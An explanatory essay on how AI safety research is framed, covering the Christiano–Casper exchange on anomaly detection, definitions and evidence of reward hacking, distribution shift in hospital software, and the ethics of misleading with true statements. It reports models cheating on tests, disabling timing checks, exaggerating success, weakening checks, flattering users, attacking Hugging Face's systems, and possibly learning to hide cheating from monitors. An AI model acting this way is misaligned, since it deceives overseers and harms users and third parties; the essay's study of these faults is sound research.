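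Motives can also affect what a trial compares. A company could test its new drug against a poor alternative, measure everything accurately, and still tell doctors little about which drug to prescribe. *Negative pressure wound therapy* lists the choice of inappropriate comparators among the problems associated with industry sponsorship. One manufacturer had sponsored about two thirds of the trials of that therapy, which uses suction to help wounds heal. There was too little evidence to show whether this had affected the results.

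A sponsor's trials may succeed for reasons other than bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1 per cent of 303 trials funded only by industry and 80.1 per cent of 106 trials with mixed funding. The difference might arise because companies pay for the whole trial when they have a promising drug. An AI safety researcher who fears catastrophe may likewise find more failures than other people because she knows where to look.

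The comparison with medicine has limits, since a drug company earns money from a favourable result and a researcher worried about AI risk usually has nothing to sell. But she may still gain grants and attention by finding an alarming failure, and may sincerely overestimate how far it generalises.

### Truth, importance and the use of money

The professor could accept every recording of the robot and still object that the experiment doesn't matter for office robots, or that the money should have gone elsewhere. A defender who proves that the finding is true has not proved that it matters for the stated use or that the experiment was the best use of the funds.

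Whether the finding matters for office robots depends on facts about the industry. Manufacturers may not train their robots with camera-based rewards, or they may catch the fault in an afternoon's testing. The researcher's motive doesn't change these facts, but it matters to readers who can't check them and have to trust her when she says the fault is important.

Motive matters more directly to whether a project was the best use of the funds, because that depends on what the funds were for. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated funding call, Paul Christiano wrote that he was interested in existential risk from AI "rather than causing short-term problems", and that there would naturally be a bias towards topics he considered important. A researcher with an excellent plan for preventing errors in hospital software could see that this money was meant for something else. A donor who cared only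 about hospitals would want to be told just as clearly about Christiano's priorities before giving money to someone who shared them.

### Christiano's anomaly detector

Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems" and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has explained why he would not want to present his own research as work on present-day failures. He had published an essay arguing that AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, agreed with the essay's main claim but wrote a reply urging AI safety researchers to emphasise the connections between the two. Casper argued that present harms matter in themselves, that dealing with them would produce tools and policies useful against greater dangers, and that the field needed more allies.

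Christiano agreed with much of this. He thought some near-term uses of alignment research could plausibly be top priorities for people trying to do good. But he wanted to be clear about what he cared about, partly because he saw a significant risk of misleading people by accident.

Christiano's example was mechanistic anomaly detection. An ordinary anomaly detector might flag a photograph that differs from a system's training images, whereas a mechanistic detector looks inside the system for signs that it produced a normal-looking answer in an abnormal way. Christiano expected people who took this for research on preventing self-driving car crashes to evaluate it wrongly. Many of his technical decisions would seem "very weird" to them, and trying to satisfy a reviewer who thought this way would push his research in an unhealthy direction. The same confusion might make others more enthusiastic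 about his work, for reasons he regarded as "kind of dishonest".

This surprised Casper, because he expected a good anomaly detector to be useful for cars too. Christiano replied by describing two problems that ARC mainly had in mind.

One concern was that an AI might understand the world very differently from people, and answer their questions by predicting what a human would say instead of reporting what is true. The two answers would usually be the same, so training might not reveal which one the AI was giving. They could differ disastrously if the AI had a plan that would permanently fool people. Christiano thought this was very unlikely to be a serious problem for self-driving cars. Engineers can find out where a pedestrian actually was and train the system on the correct answer, and the system probably doesn't understand the physical world so differently from people.

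The other problem was an AI that can tell when people are testing it and behaves differently once it believes it is free to act. A car that brakes too late in heavy rain is simply bad at driving in the rain and has no plan to behave differently when it isn't being tested.

Christiano added that self-driving cars had far more pressing problems than the two ARC worked on, and that ARC's approach was highly theoretical because researchers might be unable to study those two directly until shortly before they became catastrophic. He said anyone who thought ARC was trying to make existing systems reliable should ask why it didn't find out which failures mattered most in cars and work on those. He accepted that one could argue for basic theory even with that goal, but he thought that argument was much weaker and didn't really believe it.

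Casper replied that any misaligned model has a bug, because some inputs or surroundings will make it do bad things. He struggled to think of a tool that would find insidious bugs but miss other bugs. Christiano hoped that his methods would solve a broader set of problems too, so they disagreed more about how to describe the research in the meantime than about what might eventually be useful.

Another participant suggested a tool that checks whether a model is truthfully reporting what it knows. This would do little for a self-driving car, because the car isn't choosing to drive imperfectly when it knows how to drive perfectly. Casper answered that contrastive probing, the method behind one such tool, could have quite different applications. It looks for a property inside a model by comparing how the model processes contrasting inputs. They agreed that making the probe more reliable in general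 could help with cars, while refining it specifically to detect truthfulness might help only with systems that have some conception of truth.

Casper's argument is a good reason to expect useful by-products, but it doesn't answer Christiano's worry about evaluation. A laboratory developing a spacesuit may discover a better fabric for firefighters, but a fire brigade that had paid for the spacesuit would still want to know why it had to withstand a vacuum.

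Christiano conceded that the near-term description suits some research better. His example was adversarial evaluation and training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a system fail and train it to handle them. This could plausibly make present systems more reliable, and he thought people might also want to apply it to future ones. Even in this case, he thought the description might mislead an evaluator.

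### A test of the stated motive

This exchange suggests that readers and authors should ask whether a project's design choices would make sense if the stated motive were the only one. If they would, an undisclosed motive does little harm to readers' judgement of the design, because readers who believe the stated motive will still apply suitable standards. If they wouldn't, readers may mistake sensible decisions for errors, or admire the work for something it was never meant to do. The author then needs to state the other motive so that readers can assess the design properly.

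Ordinary commercial needs easily justify the speech recognition example in "Concrete Problems", since a company that sells transcripts would want its program to detect when a recording is too noisy to transcribe. It is less clear that they justify the passage on trip wires. Amodei and colleagues considered an agent capable enough to recognise a trap and misbehave somewhere else, which is more caution than a maker of vacuum cleaners would seem to need. They also wrote that their research should help with long-term risks, so a reader could find the missing reason. Preventing car crashes would not justify work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which is why Christiano objected to presenting it as research on that problem.

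Failing the test doesn't show what the other motive is. Researchers make odd choices because they are short of money, curious or mistaken, and some odd choices turn out to be good. A reviewer from another field may find a design strange only because she doesn't understand it. The author is usually better placed to apply the test, as Christiano did to his own research.

Passing the test is also limited evidence, because the test covers how researchers study a problem and not why they chose it. Suppose car manufacturers face ten faults, and a researcher picks the ninth most serious because it might also occur in a superintelligent machine. He studies it exactly as a car engineer would. Each design choice in his study makes sense, his findings are true and manufacturers can use them, but a funder who wanted to prevent as many crashes as possible should have paid someone else. The funder could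 notice this only by comparing the researcher's proposal with research he didn't propose.

### Product safety under another name

Researchers can also describe their work as protection against existential risk when it would make just as much sense as ordinary product testing. "The Projection Problem", a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that this often happens when researchers apply an agenda designed for superintelligent AI to present language models. They end up evaluating models, monitoring them and trying to make them misbehave. AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for this work anyway, because they need it to sell their products.

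The author accepted that superintelligent AI poses serious existential risks and considered product safety important, but objected to funding it with money meant for neglected research on existential risk. The author compared this to a charity that sets out to protect people from rogue autonomous vehicles and pays researchers to make current vehicles safer. The researchers would do valuable work, but people would adopt autonomous vehicles faster as a result. In AI, wider adoption would also help pay for the next, more capable systems.

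The post also questioned experiments that test present models for deception or self-preservation. Its author thought they mainly show whether a model can reason through the scenario that researchers give it, and that present models were too inconsistent to carry out long deceptive plans. The point about inconsistency is the weakest part of the case, because models' abilities change within months, but the complaint about funding doesn't depend on it.

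Researchers can mislabel their work in this way without planning to mislead anyone. One commenter with experience of AI research described how this can happen. A researcher thinks alignment may be important and wants to run an experiment. She can't test the long-term harm directly, so she tests something similar on a small model and explains the experiment by talking about the long-term harm. The commenter compared her to psychologists who set out to understand the nature of the mind but study 20 undergraduates because that is what they can afford.

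"The Projection Problem" is an opinion piece that doesn't count mislabelled projects, and its author said the criticism didn't apply to all AI safety research. Commercial incentives may also be weaker than the author assumes. A company has good reason to fix a fault that annoys its customers, but less reason to fix one that mainly harms other people. A commenter on Casper's essay thought the case for near-term work was strongest for widely used products whose makers had little incentive to solve the problem, such as systems that recommend videos and posts.

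Where the post is right, donors who gave money to prevent extinction have a complaint. Telling them that the faults were real would not answer it, because they might reasonably have expected AI companies to pay for finding those faults.

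## How real reward hacking and distribution shift have proved to be

This defence depends on the faults being real, whatever motivated their study. In 2016 the claim that they were real was partly a forecast. Amodei and colleagues illustrated reward hacking mainly with an imaginary robot, and they expected their five problems to matter more as AI systems became more capable. They thought a system might need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, which could explain why so few people had studied the problem. If engineers had since found such faults to be rare or easy to fix, the academics who took up the work would have good reason to complain, even if nobody had hidden a motive from them.

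### A definition of reward hacking

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Every policy has an expected score on the measure its designers use, known as the proxy, and an expected score on what they actually want. Write P(π) for the proxy score of a policy π, and V(π) for its true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, called a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

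P(π′) > P(π) and V(π′) < V(π).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and lowers the value.

Suppose a customer wants a program that corrects misspelt addresses, and tests each candidate on ten of them. One program passes eight tests and corrects 80 per cent of real addresses. Another passes all ten because it contains the expected answers to the test addresses, but it does nothing with any other address. Choosing the second program raises the proxy, the number of tests passed, from 8 to 10, but lowers the true value, the share of real addresses corrected, from 80 per cent to almost nothing.

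A proxy can leave something out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues imagined a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though they are worth twice as much. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy still ignores the kitchen, but it is unhackable because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true measure. But they proved that once every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two gives every policy the same score.

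This makes reward hacking nearly unavoidable in theory, but gives little indication of how often it happens. The proof shows that a harmful switch exists, but a real training process may never make it, and the loss may be small. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to predict whether the resulting policy will do good or harm, let alone whether it will be catastrophic.

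In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a definition of reward hacking closer to what engineers complain about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, which they call the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy then achieves less true reward than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation, for example, a designer might reward a few self-driving cars for raising the average speed, because among human drivers higher speeds go with shorter journeys. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and total journey time increased. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood sugar regulation, and in a language model trained on human ratings.

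They also found that penalising a policy for straying too far from the situations and actions of the base policy was an effective remedy in all these settings. A sceptic can fairly count this as evidence that reward hacking is a manageable engineering fault. But the remedy requires a base policy whose behaviour is already acceptable, and it limits how far a system can depart from that behaviour. Designers who want an AI to find strategies that no person has thought of will be tempted to relax the penalty.

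### Cheating on programming tasks

Some of the clearest evidence from commercial systems comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. The paper concentrated on OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip and compared the program's output with a correct answer. The program searched the testing software, found the correct answer already stored there, and returned it. It also disabled a step that METR needed for timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

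METR counted such behaviour in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 per cent) on one collection of tasks, RE-Bench, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (about 0.7 per cent) on another, HCAST. All 39 RE-Bench cases came from three groups of tasks, and on one task o3 cheated in all 21 runs. METR thought that o3 might have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring program there, although those tasks may also have been harder. Quoting only the 21 out of 21 or only the 0.7 per cent would give a misleading picture of how often o3 cheats.

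METR's counts of reward hacking may be too low. Its staff looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and used another AI model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand. When they tried both methods on the same runs by an older model, each method missed cases that the other found. They also had trouble deciding what to count. In many runs o3 tried to read leaked answers that did not exist, and METR counted this as reward hacking because the model might have learned to do this in training.

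The imaginary cleaning robot has no understanding of what its owners want, and neither did the programs in older examples of reward hacking. But when METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user intended.

METR also tried changing the instructions on the task where o3 always cheated, with 20 runs for each version. The model planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original wording, 16 when asked not to cheat, 19 when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended, and 14 when told that the result would help researchers at Stanford fight Alzheimer's disease. With so few runs the differences could be chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. METR acknowledged that the Alzheimer's story was somewhat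 contrived and that o3 might have acted differently if it had believed the stakes were real.

These results settle much of the factual dispute about present harm. A company that buys code because it passes the tests may get code that doesn't work, and telling the model to be honest may not help. People cheat this way far less, at least in METR's experience. METR paid its human testers according to their scores and knew of only one who had cheated similarly, although they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

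In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reviewed later cases for MIRI. In one, the software company Cursor used an AI model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The auditing model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Outside benchmarks, the research group Transluce examined transcripts of people using coding assistants. It found high rates of models exaggerating their success and of models weakening the checks on their work, and rated the behaviour severe in nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts.

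An AI model made the Cursor judgements and could have misclassified remembered solutions as original ones, or the reverse. MIRI's fear of human extinction may have influenced which cases Rogero chose, but the evidence comes from other organisations.

### Flattery in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users encountered a related problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind it. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

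OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Suppose 60 per cent of users press thumbs-up when ChatGPT points out a flaw in their business plan, and 75 per cent do so when it praises the plan. Training on the buttons will favour praise, even when the plan is bad and the user needs the criticism. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

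Much of OpenAI's testing before the launch had the same weakness as the training. The update generally did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the standard tests measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

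OpenAI did not call the episode reward hacking, and its explanation was tentative. It said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, "may have played a part" in combination, so nobody can say that the buttons alone were responsible. The episode still closely resembles the definition of reward hacking, since the company raised the measured approval of its product and made the product worse. It also caused trouble for users, some of whom were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

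The episode is less useful to someone arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday, so a sceptic who expects engineers to find and fix faults can say that they did so within days. They were able to act quickly because the flattery was obvious once many people were using the model. The sceptic's argument would be weaker for a fault that was harder to notice.

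Sometimes the result is odd but harmless. Rogero describes how OpenAI tried to give a model a "nerdy" personality and accidentally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them. Without noticing the fault, OpenAI used some of the model's answers to train other models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

### When nobody can tell how capable a model is

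Reward hacking can also spoil the measurements people use to judge whether a model is dangerous. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task forbade. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

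The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

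The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and each method has a defect. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have done the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

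METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test results OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

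This finding is more directly relevant to the long-term worry than a bad piece of code is. OpenAI's safety framework sets a "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself, and METR was asked, in effect, whether Sol had reached it. People who hope to stop before AI becomes dangerously capable need to know when a model is getting close. METR had to infer from indirect evidence whether Sol had reached the threshold.

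Rogero reports general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating. But a model may look for a way around the new restrictions. When researchers working on Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the models tried other commands. In its 2025 post, METR called the cheating it had observed "relatively benign (if annoying)" and thought that situations in which such cheating did substantial harm were rather contrived. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. The attack harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the tests.

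### Whether better models cheat more

The argument for catastrophe begins with the claim that reward hacking persists as models become more capable. There is good evidence that it has persisted so far, since some of the most capable models of 2026 still game their tests, in more elaborate ways than o3 did. METR found, for example, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark.

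It is less clear that models cheat more often as they improve. Rogero describes the results as mixed. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench found less reward hacking in more capable models. Another benchmark found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions, so a model could appear to have stopped cheating only because the test had become too easy for it.

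The defence of near-term framing doesn't depend on the rate of reward hacking rising, since a fault that stays common is worth studying. The argument for catastrophe doesn't strictly depend on it either, because a system that cheats on one task in a thousand could do more damage than one that cheats on every other task, if it has access to more important things. But someone who tells a conference that reward hacking inevitably gets worse with capability claims more than these studies support.

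### Whether cheating leads to worse behaviour

To someone worried about extinction, a model that learns to cheat on tests and then misbehaves in other ways is more worrying than bad code. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) examines this possibility. According to Rogero, learning to reward hack drastically increased the model's rate of deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. This resembles distribution shift, since good behaviour in one setting did not carry over to another.

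This result is the most direct experimental link between reward hacking, the modest problem described in "Concrete Problems", and the fears that the paper left in the background. It shows that training can connect the two, but not that ordinary training usually does. Anthropic also found a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that hacks its reward is then following instructions instead of defying them, and the bad behaviour spreads less. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why this works and have found gaps in it. Since a change of wording can reduce the spread of bad behaviour, that spread depends on more than the cheating itself.

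METR had already described how reward hacking might favour dangerous models. A model that shares its developers' aims will seldom cheat, but one with other aims may cheat to get a high score, so training that rewards successful cheating favours models with other aims. METR also worried about plans to have AI do safety research. Progress in capability is fairly easy to measure, for instance by how fast a program runs, while progress in safety is harder to measure and so easier to fake. Reward hacking might therefore slow safety research more than capability research.

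METR warned that if developers punish every case of cheating they detect, a model may learn to cheat in ways they can't detect. It cited experiments in which heavy training against a monitor had that result. With OpenAI's help, METR had confirmed that o3 openly discussed its plans to cheat in its written reasoning. A model trained not to write down such plans might keep cheating without the warning signs. METR preferred to fix the test whenever a model exploits it.

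A year later METR took some comfort from Sol's misbehaving openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating, the company would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

A sceptic could object that METR's fear is impossible to refute, since METR would worry whether or not a model cheated. The objection is fair if the only evidence is how often outsiders catch a model cheating. METR's answer was that outsiders need more than that, including deep access to a developer's internal systems, to tell whether a model has stopped cheating or has learned to evade the monitors. Until they have it, a fall in detected cheating would be consistent with both the sceptic's view and the fear of catastrophe,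 so neither side should make much of it.

### A definition of distribution shift

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines a distribution shift as any difference between the joint distribution of the training data, p(x, y), and the joint distribution of the data a program receives in use, q(x, y). Here x is the input, such as a photograph, and y is the correct label, such as "pedestrian". Each distribution gives the frequency of every combination of x and y.

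Suppose a program recognises pedestrians with 95 per cent accuracy by day and 60 per cent by night. If 90 per cent of the photographs come from daytime, its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 per cent.

The manufacturer then sells it to a delivery company that works mostly after dark, so that only 30 per cent of the photographs come from daytime. Accuracy falls to

0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5 per cent.

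The program is no worse than before on either kind of photograph, and only the mix has changed. A shift can also raise accuracy, since a company that did 95 per cent of its driving in daytime would get 93.25 per cent.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls a change in the mix of groups sub-population shift, and distinguishes it from several other kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the program sees different inputs but the right answer for each input stays the same. In label shift, some answers become more or less common. In concept shift, the right answer itself changes, as when a new drug changes the best treatment for a patient whose records are the same. Retraining a program on more night photographs could help with covariate shift, but after concept shift, old examples would teach it the wrong answer.

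### Programs in hospitals

Medicine has some of the best evidence, because hospitals use predictive programs and keep records of what happened to patients. One well-known program, made by Epic, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers tested its first version in external validations at various hospitals, including a much-discussed one from 2021. They measured how often the program gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, called the AUC, and a perfect program would score 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

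Epic has since produced a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems, where the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement on the older range. But performance still varied a good deal between institutions, and staff received a great many alerts, most of which were false alarms or little more useful than false alarms. The researchers advised each hospital to test the program on its own patients.

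Label shift can change how useful such alerts are even if the program recognises sepsis equally well everywhere. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other patients. In a hospital where 50 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so about 30 per cent are correct. Where only 10 in 1,000 develop it, the program raises 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7 per cent are correct. Hospitals may also differ in how they define and record sepsis, so the range of published results does not measure distribution shift alone.

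Programs can also learn a shortcut that works only on data like their training data. Rogero recounts a 2018 study in which programs meant to detect pneumonia in chest scans had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. Rogero classes this as reward hacking, since the programs scored well without doing the intended task. The same fault is an equally good example of distribution shift, because the programs did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

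Other studies suggest that the damage is often slow or slight. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes an evaluation of programs that predict deaths in hospital, based on 1.83 million patient records from Maryland between 2016 and 2018. The programs could remain effective for more than a year after training and then declined gradually, which gives a hospital time to retrain them. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour-detection program on tissue images from two outside sites. Measuring the shift in the images gave a useful warning of change but did not reliably predict whether the program's performance would fall to a harmful degree. Counting every shift as a safety failure would greatly exaggerate the problem.

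Hospitals still need to find out which shifts matter, and the true answers may arrive too late. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a program that ran alongside two working screening services without affecting any patient's care. The researchers used past data to set its threshold for raising an alarm, and reviewed the threshold after two weeks. Nobody yet knew which women had cancer, so the researchers checked how many the program would have called back for further tests, and aimed to keep this rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. This was a sensible proxy, but a program could meet that target while calling back the wrong women.

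It isn't always clear who should do this checking. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* draws on interviews with people in the field. They commonly reported that programs failed when the data changed, and one described a model that did very well for one group of patients and then stopped working for others. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that machine learning researchers still pay too little attention to programs once they are in use. That supports the people who, in 2016 and 2021, asked conferences to take distribution shift seriously.

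All the hospital evidence concerns present harm. A sepsis program does not make plans, and when it fails, the remedies are to monitor it, retrain it and sometimes switch it off.

Christiano's worry about an AI that behaves differently once testing ends involves another kind of shift, from the test to real use. Such an AI would need to recognise when it is being tested. METR saw some of this ability in Sol, which showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the environment in which METR was testing it. Recognising a test is very different from behaving well only during tests, but it is more relevant to the long-term worry than the sepsis alerts are, because the sepsis program cannot detect which hospital is testing it or why.

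### Real accidents and the 2016 categories

A problem can be real without being the main cause of the accidents people want to prevent. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems from "Concrete Problems" with real-world failures. They did not examine reward hacking or distribution shift under those names, but their results affect how much the whole list can explain.

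For the problem of learning safely by trial and error, they looked at two fatal car crashes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Arizona because, according to press reports, its software did not identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. US investigators concentrated on causes other than distribution shift, though both crashes could be seen as examples of it. Uber's test driver had been looking at a phone, and managers could check recordings of their drivers but rarely did. The investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla crash, the driver could have taken control, but relied too much on the system and did not understand its limits.

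As their example of harmful side effects, Raji and Dobbe chose a lawsuit against Netflix, which had exposed private viewing records in a competition to improve its recommendations. The harm came from the company's decision to release the data, not from anything unexpected in the recommendation program. "Concrete Problems" treats an accident as a result that the designer did not intend, so it says little about harm to others that the designer accepts. Raji and Dobbe also pointed to harms that arise before a system makes any decision, such as low pay for the people who label its training data.

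Raji and Dobbe's third case was a cancer adviser that IBM built for a hospital in Texas, which invested $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept the program from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and published studies. In 2018 a new drug changed how doctors should treat some lung cancers, but its approval was based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and four cases were too few to change the program's advice. Raji and Dobbe discussed this as a problem of oversight when the true goal is expensive to check. It also fits the definition of concept shift, because the right treatment had changed for patients with the same disease. These technical terms describe the failure well, although Raji and Dobbe thought it might have been better to use machine learning for something else. IBM had been more successful with genetic data, which is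 more structured and consistent.

Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should study engineering practice, test their categories against real cases, and consider everyone a system affects as well as its designer's intentions. Their short workshop paper uses a handful of cases chosen to illustrate particular problems, so it can't show what share of accidents has organisational causes. The evidence on o3 and Sol is also years newer than most of their cases, and poor management would not by itself explain why a model cheats when told not to.

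Their criticism still limits what a defender can claim. The technical problems that Amodei and colleagues listed are real. But a government that relied on the list to learn what causes deaths from self-driving cars might have paid for a better pedestrian detector and never asked whether Uber's managers were watching the recordings.

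## When selective emphasis becomes deception

METR's tests of o3 show that reward hacking is a real fault, but they don't show why any particular researcher chose to study it. Every statement a paper makes about the fault could be true, and readers could still come away with a false belief about its authors' purpose. But every author has to emphasise some things over others, so a critic needs to explain what separates a dishonest selection from a harmless one.

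### Lying and misleading

In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), a talk about statistics, the philosopher Jennifer Saul said she would be lying if she told people "I'm an expert on statistics" in order to deceive them. If she truthfully said that she had appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel, she would be misleading people if she meant them to conclude that she was an expert.

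According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Saul's book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) argues that people lie when they say something they believe to be false in a "warranting context", a setting where they explicitly or implicitly guarantee that their words are true. The definition excludes slips of the tongue, metaphor, irony and hyperbole, and it does not require an intention to deceive. Saul's example is a frightened witness who denies in court that he saw a murder, although everyone knows that a security camera recorded him seeing it. He can't hope to fool anyone, but many people would still call his denial a lie.

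The introduction to a research paper is normally a warranting context, because readers assume that authors vouch for what they write. An author who writes "we study this fault to make office robots safer" is lying if she has no interest in office robots.

Vaguer statements are harder to judge. Saul imagined two nurses discussing a patient, Dave. One holds up a bottle of heart medicine and asks whether Dave has had enough. The other, who wants Dave to die, says he has. The answer could mean enough heart medicine, or enough of whatever is in the bottle. On Saul's account, someone whose statement has several acceptable meanings lies only if he believes all of them are false. "We want AI to be safe" can also mean several things. A researcher who mainly fears extinction but would also like fewer car crashes believes every reading of it, so she isn't lying, even if she knows her listeners will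 think only of cars.

A critic therefore has to argue that misleading people can be as bad as lying to them. Saul thought it generally is. One of the stronger arguments against her view, from the philosopher Jonathan Adler's reading of Kant, is that a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, but someone who misleads is only partly responsible, because the listener is a rational person who drew the inference. Saul replied that a mugger is equally guilty whether the victim kept to safe streets or wandered through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet on show. She thought people excuse misleading statements because they confuse their judgement of an act with their judgement of the person who did it.

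The reviewer found the comparison unsettling. Even a reckless victim can be mugged without doing anything, whereas a misled listener has to form the false belief. This objection is strongest when the listener has reason to be suspicious and can check. A customer who hears a dealer praise a car's paintwork should ask about the engine. But a professor who read about a cleaning robot had little reason to wonder about extinction. She also could not have discovered the authors' motives by thinking harder, because only they knew them.

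Saul also argued that our judgement of many historical cases depends on the speaker's moral motivation. A defender of AI safety researchers might welcome that, since wanting to save humanity is a better motive than wanting to sell a car. But a good enough motive could excuse a lie as well as a misleading truth, so this argument doesn't favour authors who mislead without saying anything false over authors who lie.

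### Experiments on misleading with the truth

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies how people use and judge paltering, which it defines as actively using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose a company's sales have grown for ten years, but its negotiator expects no growth next year. If the other side asks about next year, he lies if he says sales will grow, and palters if he says they have grown for ten years. If the other side says it expects growth and he stays silent, he commits what the paper calls a lie by omission.

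They first surveyed 184 managers on a negotiation course. Fifty-two per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21 per cent said they lied outright that often. Thirty-two per cent considered their palters honest, while 5 per cent considered their lies honest. One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has since faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On the website Many Co-Authors, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for this survey, and the fourth says he doesn't know. Any doubts about her data therefore affect the survey more than the experiments.

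In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could choose between the truth and a lie, and others between the truth and a palter, saying that the car drove smoothly and had started last week in freezing weather. A sale earned the participant a dollar. The researchers set the chance of a sale at 30 per cent for the truth, 60 per cent for the palter and 80 per cent for the lie. Although a lie was most likely to earn the dollar, 55 per cent of those who could lie did so, compared with 71 per cent of those who could palter.

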